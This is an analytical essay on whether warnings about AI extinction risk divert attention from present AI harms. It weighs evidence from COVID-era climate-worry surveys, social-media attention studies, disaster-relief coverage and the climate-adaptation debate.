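# Does Warning About One Risk Crowd Out Another? Climate, Nuclear, Security and Health Precedents for the AI Dispute

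## The claim that AI catastrophe warnings crowd out present harms

Some people warn that artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Others work on present harms, the damage AI does now, such as a biased loan decision or a wrongful arrest after a face-matching error. In 2023 many researchers and writers on present harms made the distraction claim, arguing that extinction warnings are themselves harmful because they pull attention, money and laws away from people whom AI is already hurting. The alleged effect is called displacement, or crowding out. It occurs when one risk gets less attention, money, staff or law than it would have had because another risk got more.

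People argued about whether warning of one risk crowds out another in climate policy, nuclear policy, counter-terrorism and public health before they argued about it in AI. Some of those disputes left behind budgets, staffing records, polls and experiments that anyone can check. This evidence is worth examining because both sides of the AI dispute have mostly just asserted their answer.

### What the critics said in 2023

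A series of warnings in spring 2023 set off the dispute. In March an open letter called for a temporary halt to AI development. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the field's best-known scientists signed it.

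Critics responded quickly to Hinton. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to recognise science fiction presented as science and attend to today's problems. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, told Fast Company that Hinton's alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Whittaker repeated the charge at a Berlin conference in June, describing an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance to dangers that may never arrive. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said the same month that a science-fiction story was distracting people from tractable problems they could start on immediately.

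*Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply by two scholars linked to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quoted the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, worded the claim most carefully in October. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Buolamwini (2023) cited people whom software falsely classifies as criminal suspects and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. She objected, more narrowly than *Nature*, to people who minimise existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, since this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative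 attention". As worded, her objection would not apply to someone who warned of extinction and also pressed for rules on facial recognition.

Much of what is called the distraction claim is a claim about priorities. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the one-sentence statement, asked why extinction should be singled out when AI poses other serious risks and when war and climate change are already pressing. A person can hold that view without believing that the warnings took anything away from other problems. Displacement is a causal claim, and it could be true even if extinction deserved priority.

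### How one danger could take from another

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the critics' fullest causal account in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They started from the premise that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can think about only so many problems, and funders have to choose. They compared AI's existential risk with asteroid strikes, which could also end humanity but on which the world spends little, because a large programme would take resources from more likely problems such as climate change.

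They replied that not everything can be a priority because attention is finite too, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A new worry would take a modest share of public discussion if each person chose topics alone, but when people follow each other's attention, a small early lead can grow until one subject dominates. Richards and colleagues added that the rules themselves can conflict. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but they may get in the way of efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. In that case, efforts to address present harms could suffer even if lawmakers had unlimited time.

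BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) offered a further mechanism, which does not depend on scarcity. It argued that catastrophe "sells too well" and makes an invasion of privacy or a chatbot's false answer look trivial by contrast.

Richards and colleagues went further than their premises allow when they wrote that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from current AI safety concerns. Moving one problem up a list of priorities moves another down, but the lower-ranked problem need not receive less, since the whole budget for AI problems can grow at the expense of something else. They also listed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises as likely to lose attention, and the more places the attention comes from, the less each has to lose. They granted, too, that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to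 AI safety in general, which works against displacement. Their account shows how displacement could happen, but not how large the effect is or whether present harms lose or gain on balance.

### The retort that nobody argues this way about anything else

Two years earlier, the economist Daron Acemoglu had made a version of the claim, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote what became the standard reply, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021). Alexander invented parallel arguments and asked why they all sound odd. Nobody says that we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead, or that we should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, or about ordinary pneumonia instead of pandemic preparedness.

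Alexander's explanation uses the economic concepts of complements and substitutes. Two concerns are complements if more interest in one increases interest in the other, as when a scandal about police violence makes people more willing to believe that police fake evidence. They are substitutes if more interest in one reduces interest in the other. They can also be so unrelated that neither affects the other in practice, even though both take up newspaper space. The distraction claim is true only if the two AI concerns are substitutes, and Alexander could hardly think of any other pair that were.

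He took the concern about money more seriously. If an agency has a fund earmarked for disability, a grant for research into cures leaves less for social support. But money for long-term AI risk did not come out of a general AI fund. It came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk, who, if they lost interest in that risk, would spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, or on a personal project, rather than on algorithmic bias.

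Price and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued that present and catastrophic AI risks share root causes, so people should tackle them together, as with air pollution and climate change. Some defenders of the warnings suspect that the quarrel is about status, because the two camps dislike each other and a win for one camp's issue raises the standing of people the other camp distrusts. They are probably partly right, but a critic who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy has a simpler reason to call it a distraction, because on that view any time spent on it is wasted, whatever it displaces.

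The retort has two weak points. First, people have argued this way about other subjects. American microbiologists protested in 2005 that biodefence money was hurting ordinary research, a complaint very close to Alexander's pneumonia example, and health planners have complained for decades about campaigns against single diseases. The cases that follow test whether such complaints were right. Second, the point about donors covers only private money. By the end of 2023 governments had also taken up extreme AI risks, and a ministry's work on different risks draws on the same money, officials and legislative time.

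### Five things a new priority can displace

Attention is the time and space people give to a subject, such as headlines, hearings and hours of a minister's week. Jecker (2024) argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk diverts attention from AI's present harms. The finite pool of attention hypothesis holds that attending more to one threat leaves less attention for others, whether or not people's feelings change.

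People's attention can shift without their worries changing. Someone may read about a war all day and stay just as anxious about the climate. The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that becoming more worried about one threat makes people less worried about others, and surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic tested it. If the hypothesis is right, worry about other threats should fall fastest in response to dread risks, which are rare events that kill many people at once. People fear these events more than their average death toll would suggest.

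Money is the easiest of the five to trace. A government or donor can add money to a budget because of the new priority (new money) or take it from existing work (moved money). Press releases often don't distinguish between the two.

Staff are harder to add than money, because a legislature can double a budget faster than anyone can train an epidemiologist. This has long been a problem in global health with vertical programmes, which target one disease and often have their own funds, staff and supply lines. A vertical programme that offers higher pay can hire nurses away from a general clinic even if the clinic's budget stays the same.

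An essay in Scientific American accused AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote in 2025 that existential concerns had "often eclipsed" material harms and drawn policymakers away from enforcing existing laws. But a single law can address both. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, though hostile to the extinction warnings, concedes that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and includes a section on future risks.

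Two further effects concern different responses to the same danger. Risk compensation, which economists often call moral hazard, means taking less care to prevent a harm because its effects seem easier to bear. For example, a family behind a new flood wall might stop asking the council to manage the river. With risk salience, hearing about the wall instead makes the danger of flooding more vivid, so the family supports managing the river as well. Climate policy has a long-running dispute over whether adaptation (adjusting to the warming that occurs) reduces or increases support for mitigation (cutting emissions to limit warming).

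### A worked example

Suppose an agency spends its whole budget of 100 on routine inspections, employing 50 trained inspectors at a cost of 2 each. After a frightening report, the government orders it to run a programme against a rare disaster. The programme costs 30 and needs 15 inspectors.

| | Total budget | Budget for routine work | Inspectors on routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 100 | 100 | 50 |
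| Budget stays at 100 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Budget rises to 130 and the agency hires 15 inspectors | 130 | 100 | 50 |
| Budget rises to 130 but nobody new is available | 130 | 100 | 35 |

If the budget stays at 100, the agency has moved 30 out of routine work, which shrinks by almost a third. If the budget rises to 130 and the agency can hire, routine work continues as before. If the budget rises but all trained inspectors already have jobs, 15 people still leave routine inspections, and the 30 they used to cost goes unspent or pays for overtime and consultants. Routine inspections then lose as many staff as they would have without the extra money, even though the budget shows no displacement. The shortage may ease in a few years if the money lasts long enough to train more inspectors.

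These verdicts all depend on the baseline, which is what the agency would have spent or done without the new priority. In the table, the baseline for routine work is its existing level of 100. Suppose instead that the government was about to raise it to 110, but dropped the increase once it had funded the disaster programme. Then the agency with 130 has lost 10 from routine work, even though none of its spending fell.

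People often confuse displacement with opportunity cost, which is the best alternative use of a resource, whether or not anyone would have chosen that use. The new 30 could have paid for 15 more routine inspectors, so the disaster programme has an opportunity cost even if it displaced nothing. Critics who show that money for a remote danger could have done more good elsewhere have shown an opportunity cost, but to show displacement they need a reason to think the money would otherwise have gone there. Alexander argued that the AI donors' money would not have.

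### Telling displacement from coincidence

The best evidence of displacement is a record of the transfer, such as a budget line cut to fund another or a list of investigators reassigned to new duties. The next best is a comparison with a similar agency, region or country that never adopted the new priority. To test whether a warning displaces attention or worry, researchers can randomly assign some people to read an alarming article about one danger, then ask everyone about the other.

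A before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, and that by September 2023 the Commission's president was using the language of existential risk. This shows that a new concern had arrived, but not that bias or privacy received less attention than they would have otherwise.

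Shares of coverage can also mislead. If newspapers print 100 articles on AI in one year, 80 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 120 of them about present harms, the share falls from 80 to 40 per cent while the number rises by half. But that rise does not show that warnings of catastrophe displaced no coverage of present harms. If the launch of popular chatbots would have led to 200 articles on present harms without the warnings, the warnings displaced 80. If it would have led to only 100, the warnings added 20.

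Sometimes efforts to address both concerns fail together. In 2024, after much of the industry fought it, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make the largest companies document and review their most advanced models. Within months, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI. The AI Now Institute describes a broader turn in Washington against AI regulation. Opposition to regulating AI at all explains the defeat of both rules meant for catastrophes and rules meant for everyday harms better than a contest between the two does.

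## COVID-19 and climate concern: are worry and attention limited?

### Weber's hypothesis and the 2008 recession

Elke Weber, a psychologist at Princeton University, proposed the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources and usually devote them to immediate dangers over distant ones. According to *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change*, Weber coined the phrase in 2006. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes some early evidence from Argentine farmers, among whom greater concern about the climate was associated with less concern about politics.

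The idea caught on after the 2008 financial crisis, when people were losing jobs and savings and concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States. Weber and the British psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh argued that economic worry had displaced climate worry, and that the decline in climate worry appeared as doubt about whether climate change was real or serious.

A recession is a poor test, though, because it builds over many months and other events can affect concern in that time. During this one, hackers published climate scientists' emails and American conservatives hardened against climate policy, either of which could have lowered concern. Rinscheid and Koos (2023) note in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures* that later studies with better measures of opinion found no such effect of recessions.

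COVID-19 was a better test because it arrived within weeks, had nothing to do with people's views on climate change, and frightened people almost everywhere at once. Several research teams had also surveyed people about climate change shortly before the pandemic and could survey the same people again. It still wasn't a clean experiment, because lockdowns stopped the school climate strikes and delayed the United Nations climate summit by a year. Climate change would therefore have lost some coverage even if journalists and readers had had attention to spare.

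### The same people, before and during the pandemic

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 people in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the respondent's own family, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it, in contrast to the doubt Whitmarsh had found after 2008. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19. For the UK alone, the two were almost level.

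Climate concern might have risen between the two surveys if there had been no pandemic. That period included the Extinction Rebellion protests, the Australian bushfires and a British law committing the country to net-zero emissions by 2050. If concern would otherwise have risen, the pandemic held it down even though the measured level stayed flat. Evensen and colleagues checked for this and found that having heard of such events did not predict any change in how serious people thought the problem was. However, they mostly asked people how serious the problem was, whereas Weber's hypothesis is about how worried they feel.

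Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) measured worry itself in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*. In January 2020 and again in January 2021, 7,998 Norwegians rated their worry about climate change on a scale from 1 to 5. Worry fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Among all respondents in each year, including those who answered only once, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39. Worry did not change significantly among people born in 1980 or later.

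Fear of the virus does not seem to explain the fall in climate worry, which would otherwise mildly support Weber. In the second survey, 2,065 of the respondents also said how much they feared that they or their family would catch the virus. If that fear had reduced worry about the climate, the most fearful people should have lost the most climate worry. Gregersen and colleagues found no relationship between fear of infection and the change in climate worry, and people who were more afraid of infection were slightly more worried about the climate. The test is limited because Norway had few deaths and respondents did not fear the virus much. The questions also covered infection but not jobs or income, so the survey could have missed an effect of economic fear.

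The broadest test is *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber. It measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. An early poster of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, reports that the data included about 20,000 survey responses, most of them from people surveyed repeatedly between December 2019 and August 2020, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry did not show the same trade-off. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too.

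Sisco and colleagues therefore found a finite pool of attention but little evidence for a finite pool of worry. But news and tweets about unemployment and the economy increased along with those about COVID-19, because the pandemic was also an economic event. In Alexander's terms, these subjects were complements to COVID-19, while climate change and terrorism were substitutes for it.

### Why the Twitter evidence seemed to disagree

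Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, using nearly 19 million tweets. According to *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), a release from their university, tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although more people were using Twitter by then. People posted fewer climate tweets when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even after Smirnov and Hsieh controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. The remaining climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took both results as support for the finite pool of worry.

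The number of tweets measures attention, so the first result agrees with Sisco and colleagues. The second result is closer to a measure of worry, but it describes tweets rather than people. Suppose that in a normal week 60 anxious members of the public and 40 climate professionals each post once about the climate. If the pandemic distracts 40 of the anxious people from posting, anxious posts fall from 60 per cent of the total to about 33 per cent, even if everyone is as worried as before.

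A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covered nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and scored them with three standard tools for detecting emotion in text. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets again fell during COVID-19 surges, most strongly in 2020 and less in each of the next two years. The larger sample doesn't rule out the possibility that the results partly reflect a change in who was posting.

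Few dispute that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) used data on every link that Americans shared on Facebook. Until late March 2020, a median of 0.25 per cent of each day's shared links concerned climate change. Over the following months the figure was 0.05 per cent, a drop of 80 per cent. The number of climate links fell too, so the share did not drop only because people were posting more links about the pandemic. Sharing of climate links recovered for a while in the autumn, when wildfires burned across the American West, and then dropped again.

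Evensen and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell in the UK during the pandemic, while concern changed little. In their sample of about 124 million UK tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. In the middle of that period, their survey panel rated climate change about as serious as before. The likely reason for the difference is that a survey question reminds people of climate change before measuring how they feel about it, while a tweet shows that someone thought of it unprompted.

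Even the total amount of attention can grow. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) tracked 645.5 million reposts by users of the social network Bluesky before and after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Users who reposted more about the war also tended to repost more about other subjects. Much of the attention to the war therefore came from extra activity.

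Shares of attention are different because they must add up to 100 per cent, so any gain for the new war is a loss for something else. Among users active throughout, the war's share of the average user's reposts rose by 2.2 percentage points in the first three months. The share for other politics, excluding the conflicts in Gaza and Ukraine, fell by 3.9 points, so the war alone can't account for the whole fall. The share for Israel–Palestine, which is closely related to the new war, rose slightly. Ukraine, a more distant subject, lost part of its audience for a while. Kalashi and colleagues found that, among users who followed these conflicts, nearly half of those who had reposted mainly about Ukraine switched to reposting mainly about Iran, though many later switched back.

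### War, inflation and falling rankings

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave researchers another sudden shock to study. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys of 27,000 people across the European Union from January 2022 and the following autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 countries, stayed the same in eight and fell in none. Europe had its hottest summer on record between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the rise. Fear rose somewhat less in countries near the fighting, so the war may have limited the increase there.

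Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed telephone interviews from autumn 2023 with 2,014 Ukrainians, more than half of whom said the war had changed their lives completely. Of that group, 56 per cent were highly concerned about suffering from climate-related weather, against 44 per cent of those whom the war had affected least. The gap remained after Błaszczyk and Dyczek adjusted for age, sex and region. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed pool of worry, though it does not prove that war makes people worry about the climate, since some people worry about everything and some pick the top of every scale. In Germany, *Current global crises and youth mental health in Germany* found that young people's worries about war held steady at 70 per cent between 2024 and 2025 while their worries about the climate, the economy and terrorism all declined slightly, although a simple trade-off between worries should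 have raised at least one of them.

Yet headlines in these years kept reporting that climate change was slipping, mostly on the basis of surveys in which people ranked problems. In an Ipsos survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, 52 per cent named war among their top three concerns and 31 per cent named climate change, as Collins (2025) reported in *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips*. With only three places, a new concern has to displace another. If a person's worry about the climate stays at 4 out of 5 while their worry about prices jumps from 3 to 5, climate drops from first place to second. In the European Commission's 2025 survey, which asked Europeans to rate the problem rather than rank it, 85 per cent called climate change serious. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, noted that climate change had fallen to fourth place in a European list of priorities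 after the invasion and the rise in inflation, but warned that underlying attitudes may not have changed much.

Rankings still matter because governments respond to the public's priorities as well as its worries. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, compiled American polls from 2007 to 2024. About 60 per cent of adults worried about global warming, but only about 35 per cent wanted it to be a top national priority, against 75 per cent for the economy. The two priorities tended to move in opposite directions from year to year, with a correlation of −0.77. This is some of the best polling evidence for some kind of limit, although it rests on fewer than twenty yearly changes and can't show which priority affected the other.

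Yoon and Yang also offer an explanation of climate's low rank that needs no draining of worry. In their model, concern about an issue in each political group moves towards

(1 − s) × I + s × f(X),

where I is how severe the problem is, X is the share of other people who seem concerned, s is how heavily people rely on others rather than on their own experience, and f is a curve that exaggerates majorities. People feel prices directly, so s is low for the economy and concern spreads evenly. They learn about the climate mostly from their own side, so s is high, and one party can become very concerned while the other hardly does. The economy then wins the comparison even if both problems are equally severe. The model takes for granted that the two issues compete, so it can't serve as evidence that they do.

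### Does lost attention change decisions?

Thinking less often about a problem may be harmless if people care about it as much as before. Two experiments from April 2022 produced different results. Rinscheid and Koos asked 5,438 Germans to imagine the coming autumn. One group read that the war in Ukraine had worsened and prices had soared, another that a new COVID-19 variant had brought back severe restrictions, a third that both had happened, and a control group that the crises were largely over. They then rated their willingness to accept higher costs and to give up personal freedoms to limit climate change. The war scenario made no significant difference to either rating. The pandemic scenario raised both slightly, by 0.13 and 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

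In a survey experiment, Laura Seelkopf, Julian Limberg and Philipp Genschel found that mentioning other crises did weaken support for taxes on fossil fuels (LMU, *Climate policy*, 2024). They asked more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries whether they supported such taxes, and about 28 per cent did. Support was 40 per cent among people who first read a sentence about the climate crisis, but only about 30 per cent when the sentence also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression.

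The wording of the final question probably explains much of the difference. Rinscheid and Koos asked about sacrifices to limit climate change, which reminded all respondents of the climate regardless of what they had just read. Seelkopf and colleagues asked about fuel taxes and left respondents to make the connection to climate change themselves. Lost attention seems to matter when the question doesn't mention the problem and people have to think of it on their own. Even then, the second crisis only cancelled the effect of the climate reminder and did not reduce support below its starting level.

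Similar averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026) asked 12,325 people in six European countries to rate the same energy policies, justified by either climate change or energy security. Average support was nearly identical, at 4.76 and 4.79 out of 7. But compared with the security argument, the climate argument raised support among people who ranked the climate crisis first and lowered it among those who put immigration or the economy first.

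All three experiments measured opinions. The best evidence on decisions about money comes from *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007). The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether television coverage made the American government more likely to send relief. Simply comparing disasters that got coverage with those that didn't would be misleading, because severe disasters attract both coverage and aid.

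Eisensee and Strömberg looked for something that changes how much coverage a disaster gets without changing how much help the victims need, and used competing news. An evening bulletin has a fixed length, so a flood that would be covered in a quiet week may be left out during the Olympics. They measured how crowded the news was by the number of minutes bulletins spent on their top three stories. If disasters that strike when the news is crowded get less coverage and less relief, and nothing else about them differs, then the missing coverage is the likely cause of the reduced relief.

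To have the same chance of receiving American relief, a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day. A disaster when the news was most crowded needed about six times as many as one when it was least crowded. These estimates are valid only if other news affects relief solely through its effect on disaster coverage. This condition is more plausible for a sports event than for a war, which could also keep aid officials busy. Officials were less likely to act on a disaster that television had not shown, which could happen without anyone caring less about the victims.

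The result applies to borderline newsworthy disasters, since a disaster as large as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami gets on air whatever else is happening. It also concerns quick decisions officials could make at their own discretion. A lower chance of relief for one disaster does not necessarily reduce total relief, because money not spent on a flood in August may still be available for a storm in October.

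Climate laws take years to write, so a few months out of the news may do them less harm. The European Union made its 2050 climate target legally binding in June 2021, during the pandemic. The United States passed its largest package of climate spending, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022, when there was a war in Europe and inflation was near a forty-year high.

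## The taboo on climate adaptation

From the early 1990s until about 2007, many environmentalists avoided talking about adaptation to climate change. They feared that people who expected to cope with a warmer world would make less effort to prevent one. The pandemic surveys tested whether separate dangers compete for worry and attention, whereas the fear here was that two responses to the same danger would compete. Avoiding the subject could itself do harm, so it matters whether the fear was justified.

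### How adaptation came to look like surrender

In the 1980s policy specialists discussed adaptation as an ordinary option, but by 1992 it had prominent opponents. Al Gore, then a US senator, called it a "kind of laziness" in his book *Earth in the Balance*, and an "arrogant faith" that people could react in time to save themselves. The UN climate convention, which governments adopted the same year, acknowledges both adaptation and mitigation, but according to Green European Journal mitigation quickly became the favourite and critics stigmatised adaptation as defeatist. In Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation*, Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute recalled that nobody talked about adaptation because people thought it meant giving up on mitigation, and it was "politically incorrect".

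Developing countries saw this period differently. Singh and Bose (2018), in *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation*, write that rich countries concentrated on mitigation and pressed poor countries to accept ambitious targets without offering enough money or technology in return. Until 2007, negotiators dealt with adaptation only alongside other subjects, such as technology transfer. Singh and Bose, who work for organisations that campaign on behalf of poorer countries, describe finance as the most contentious issue throughout, although the convention obliges developed countries to help pay for adaptation.

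The word "taboo" became attached to the subject in February 2007, when *Nature* published "Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation", a commentary by the science policy specialists Roger Pielke Jr., Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz. The commentary compared environmentalists' distaste for adaptation with the religious right's distaste for sex education. In both cases, people fear that making a behaviour safer will encourage more of it, an effect called risk compensation.

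They also objected to treating adaptation as something made necessary by failed mitigation. According to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they argued that this view left millions of poor people exposed to the dangers that climate policy was supposed to avoid. Some warming was coming whatever happened to emissions, and poor countries were already suffering from floods and droughts. They wanted governments to give adaptation at least as much institutional weight and investment as the UN convention and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emission cuts.

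The following year Gore told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind, because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Their need could justify adaptation even if it did take effort away from prevention, so his explanation doesn't show whether he had stopped believing in that trade-off. Pielke (2008), in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, welcomed the news but predicted that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as governments counted it as a cost of failing to cut emissions.

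### The case for the taboo

The environmentalists had good reasons to put cutting emissions first. *The Economist* summed up their view by comparing the situation to the Titanic, where putting out a fire on board would be desirable but the main thing was to change course. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, whereas a town that delays building a sea wall can often still build it later. Adaptation also has limits, since some low-lying islands may become uninhabitable whatever their people build. If talk of adaptation encouraged more emissions, those emissions would cause harm that no adaptation could remove.

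Some opponents of emissions cuts did use adaptation as an argument for delay. A writer for the environmental magazine Grist called President George W. Bush, the Danish author Bjørn Lomborg and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich "delayers", and warned readers not to be taken in by heartfelt faith in human adaptability. The writer argued that Hurricane Katrina had shown that preventing disasters would be cheaper and more humane than making future generations adapt to an endless series of them. In 2012 Rex Tillerson said that people would adapt to climate change, which he called an engineering problem with engineering solutions. He was then head of ExxonMobil, and an oil company has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

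Grist's writer put Pielke on the list of delayers too. This was unfair in one way, since Pielke had written that the limits of emission cuts were no argument against making them. But *Misdefining “climate change”* (Pielke, 2005) combined the case for adaptation with an attack on the Kyoto Protocol, the only treaty that required any country to cut emissions. Pielke argued that the treaty was unworkable and that even full compliance would have had no detectable effect on the climate for decades. A campaigner for ratification could reasonably take these arguments together as a case for giving up.

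*LA Times on Adaptation* (Pielke 2008) describes the belief that support for adaptation must reduce support for mitigation as one of the most "insidious" assumptions in the climate debate. The delayers' speeches don't settle whether that belief was true. They show that people who already opposed emission cuts found it convenient to recommend adaptation, but not that anyone changed sides after hearing them. The same speakers could also point to the cost of cuts and doubts about the science. Silence also had a tactical drawback, because if environmentalists won't discuss adaptation, the public will hear about it mostly from people who want to use it as an excuse for delay. Even Grist's writer accepted that the world would have to spend a lot of money on adapting.

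### What people think after hearing about adaptation

Experiments can test the fear more directly by checking whether people who hear about adaptation measures such as drought-proof farming become less keen on cutting emissions (risk compensation) or more keen (risk salience).

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. One version presented it as a way to improve efficiency, another as a way to reduce emissions and a third as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change a higher priority and gave more support to a subsidy for the technology than moderates who read the other two versions. A second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings, did not reproduce this result. Reading about adaptation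 did not reduce support for mitigation or concern about the climate in either experiment.

The next test used an unpopular policy. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 Americans an invented newspaper article about a proposed petrol tax. The control group read that failing to limit climate change could be catastrophic, while the other groups read about the costs of adapting to it. Information about these costs slightly raised support for the tax, and more specific costs raised it further. This offers environmentalists limited reassurance. They had feared that adaptation would seem cheap and easy, but the study told people that it would be expensive, which gave them a new reason to favour prevention.

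Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) came closer to testing the original worry in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*. They recruited 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers for an experiment on cover crops, which farmers plant beside or after the main crop to protect the soil. Some farmers watched a 90-second video about how cover crops could make their own farms more resilient to climate change. Others watched one about how the crops could reduce agriculture's contribution to climate change, and a control group watched nothing. All then rated their support for Norway's national agreement to cut farm emissions.

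| | Favoured the emissions agreement | Average support (1 to 7) | Later applied for a cover-crop subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 54% | 4.47 | 15.4% |
| Mitigation video | 66% | 4.80 | 16.8% |
| Adaptation video | 75% | 4.92 | 15.6% |

In the main analysis of the 369 farmers who had answered the necessary questions, the adaptation video raised support by 0.44 points compared with no video (standard error 0.18, 95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.8). A fall in support is therefore unlikely, at least for this video and these farmers. The adaptation video also raised farmers' concern about local effects of climate change, as risk salience would predict. The difference between the two videos was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that adaptation is the better message.

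Byfuglien and colleagues later checked government records and found that neither video had changed the number of farmers who applied for the subsidy. About half the farmers had said they intended to apply, but about one in six did. Cover crops are also an easy case because they help with both adaptation and mitigation, so farmers don't need to choose between the two. A finance minister comparing a sea wall with a wind farm might have to choose.

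Findings also differ on who responds to talk of adaptation. Carrico and colleagues found an effect among political moderates, and Byfuglien and colleagues found one among farmers who were already worried about the climate. In a British experiment with 800 people in 2014, adaptation messages did relatively well with people who had not been worried. Because the effect appeared in a different group each time, some of these findings are probably due to chance. The average results are more consistent, with talk of adaptation either leaving support for mitigation about the same or raising it slightly. Byfuglien and colleagues also cite five experiments that Urban and colleagues ran in four countries. In two of those experiments, thinking first about adaptation improved attitudes to mitigation.

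### Geoengineering and carbon removal

Solar geoengineering and carbon removal are a stricter test of risk compensation than adaptation is. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Carbon removal would take carbon dioxide out of the air, either with machines or by growing and storing plant material. Both are supposed to limit or reverse warming, while a sea wall leaves it in place, so people have more reason to treat them as substitutes for cutting emissions. If risk compensation is common anywhere in climate policy, it should appear in responses to these technologies.

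The largest experiment, reported in Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, involved about 340,000 people on Facebook. It compared ordinary climate messages with messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal, and measured whether people went on to support a large American environmental group. The messages about geoengineering or carbon removal mostly had little effect on support. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme framings.

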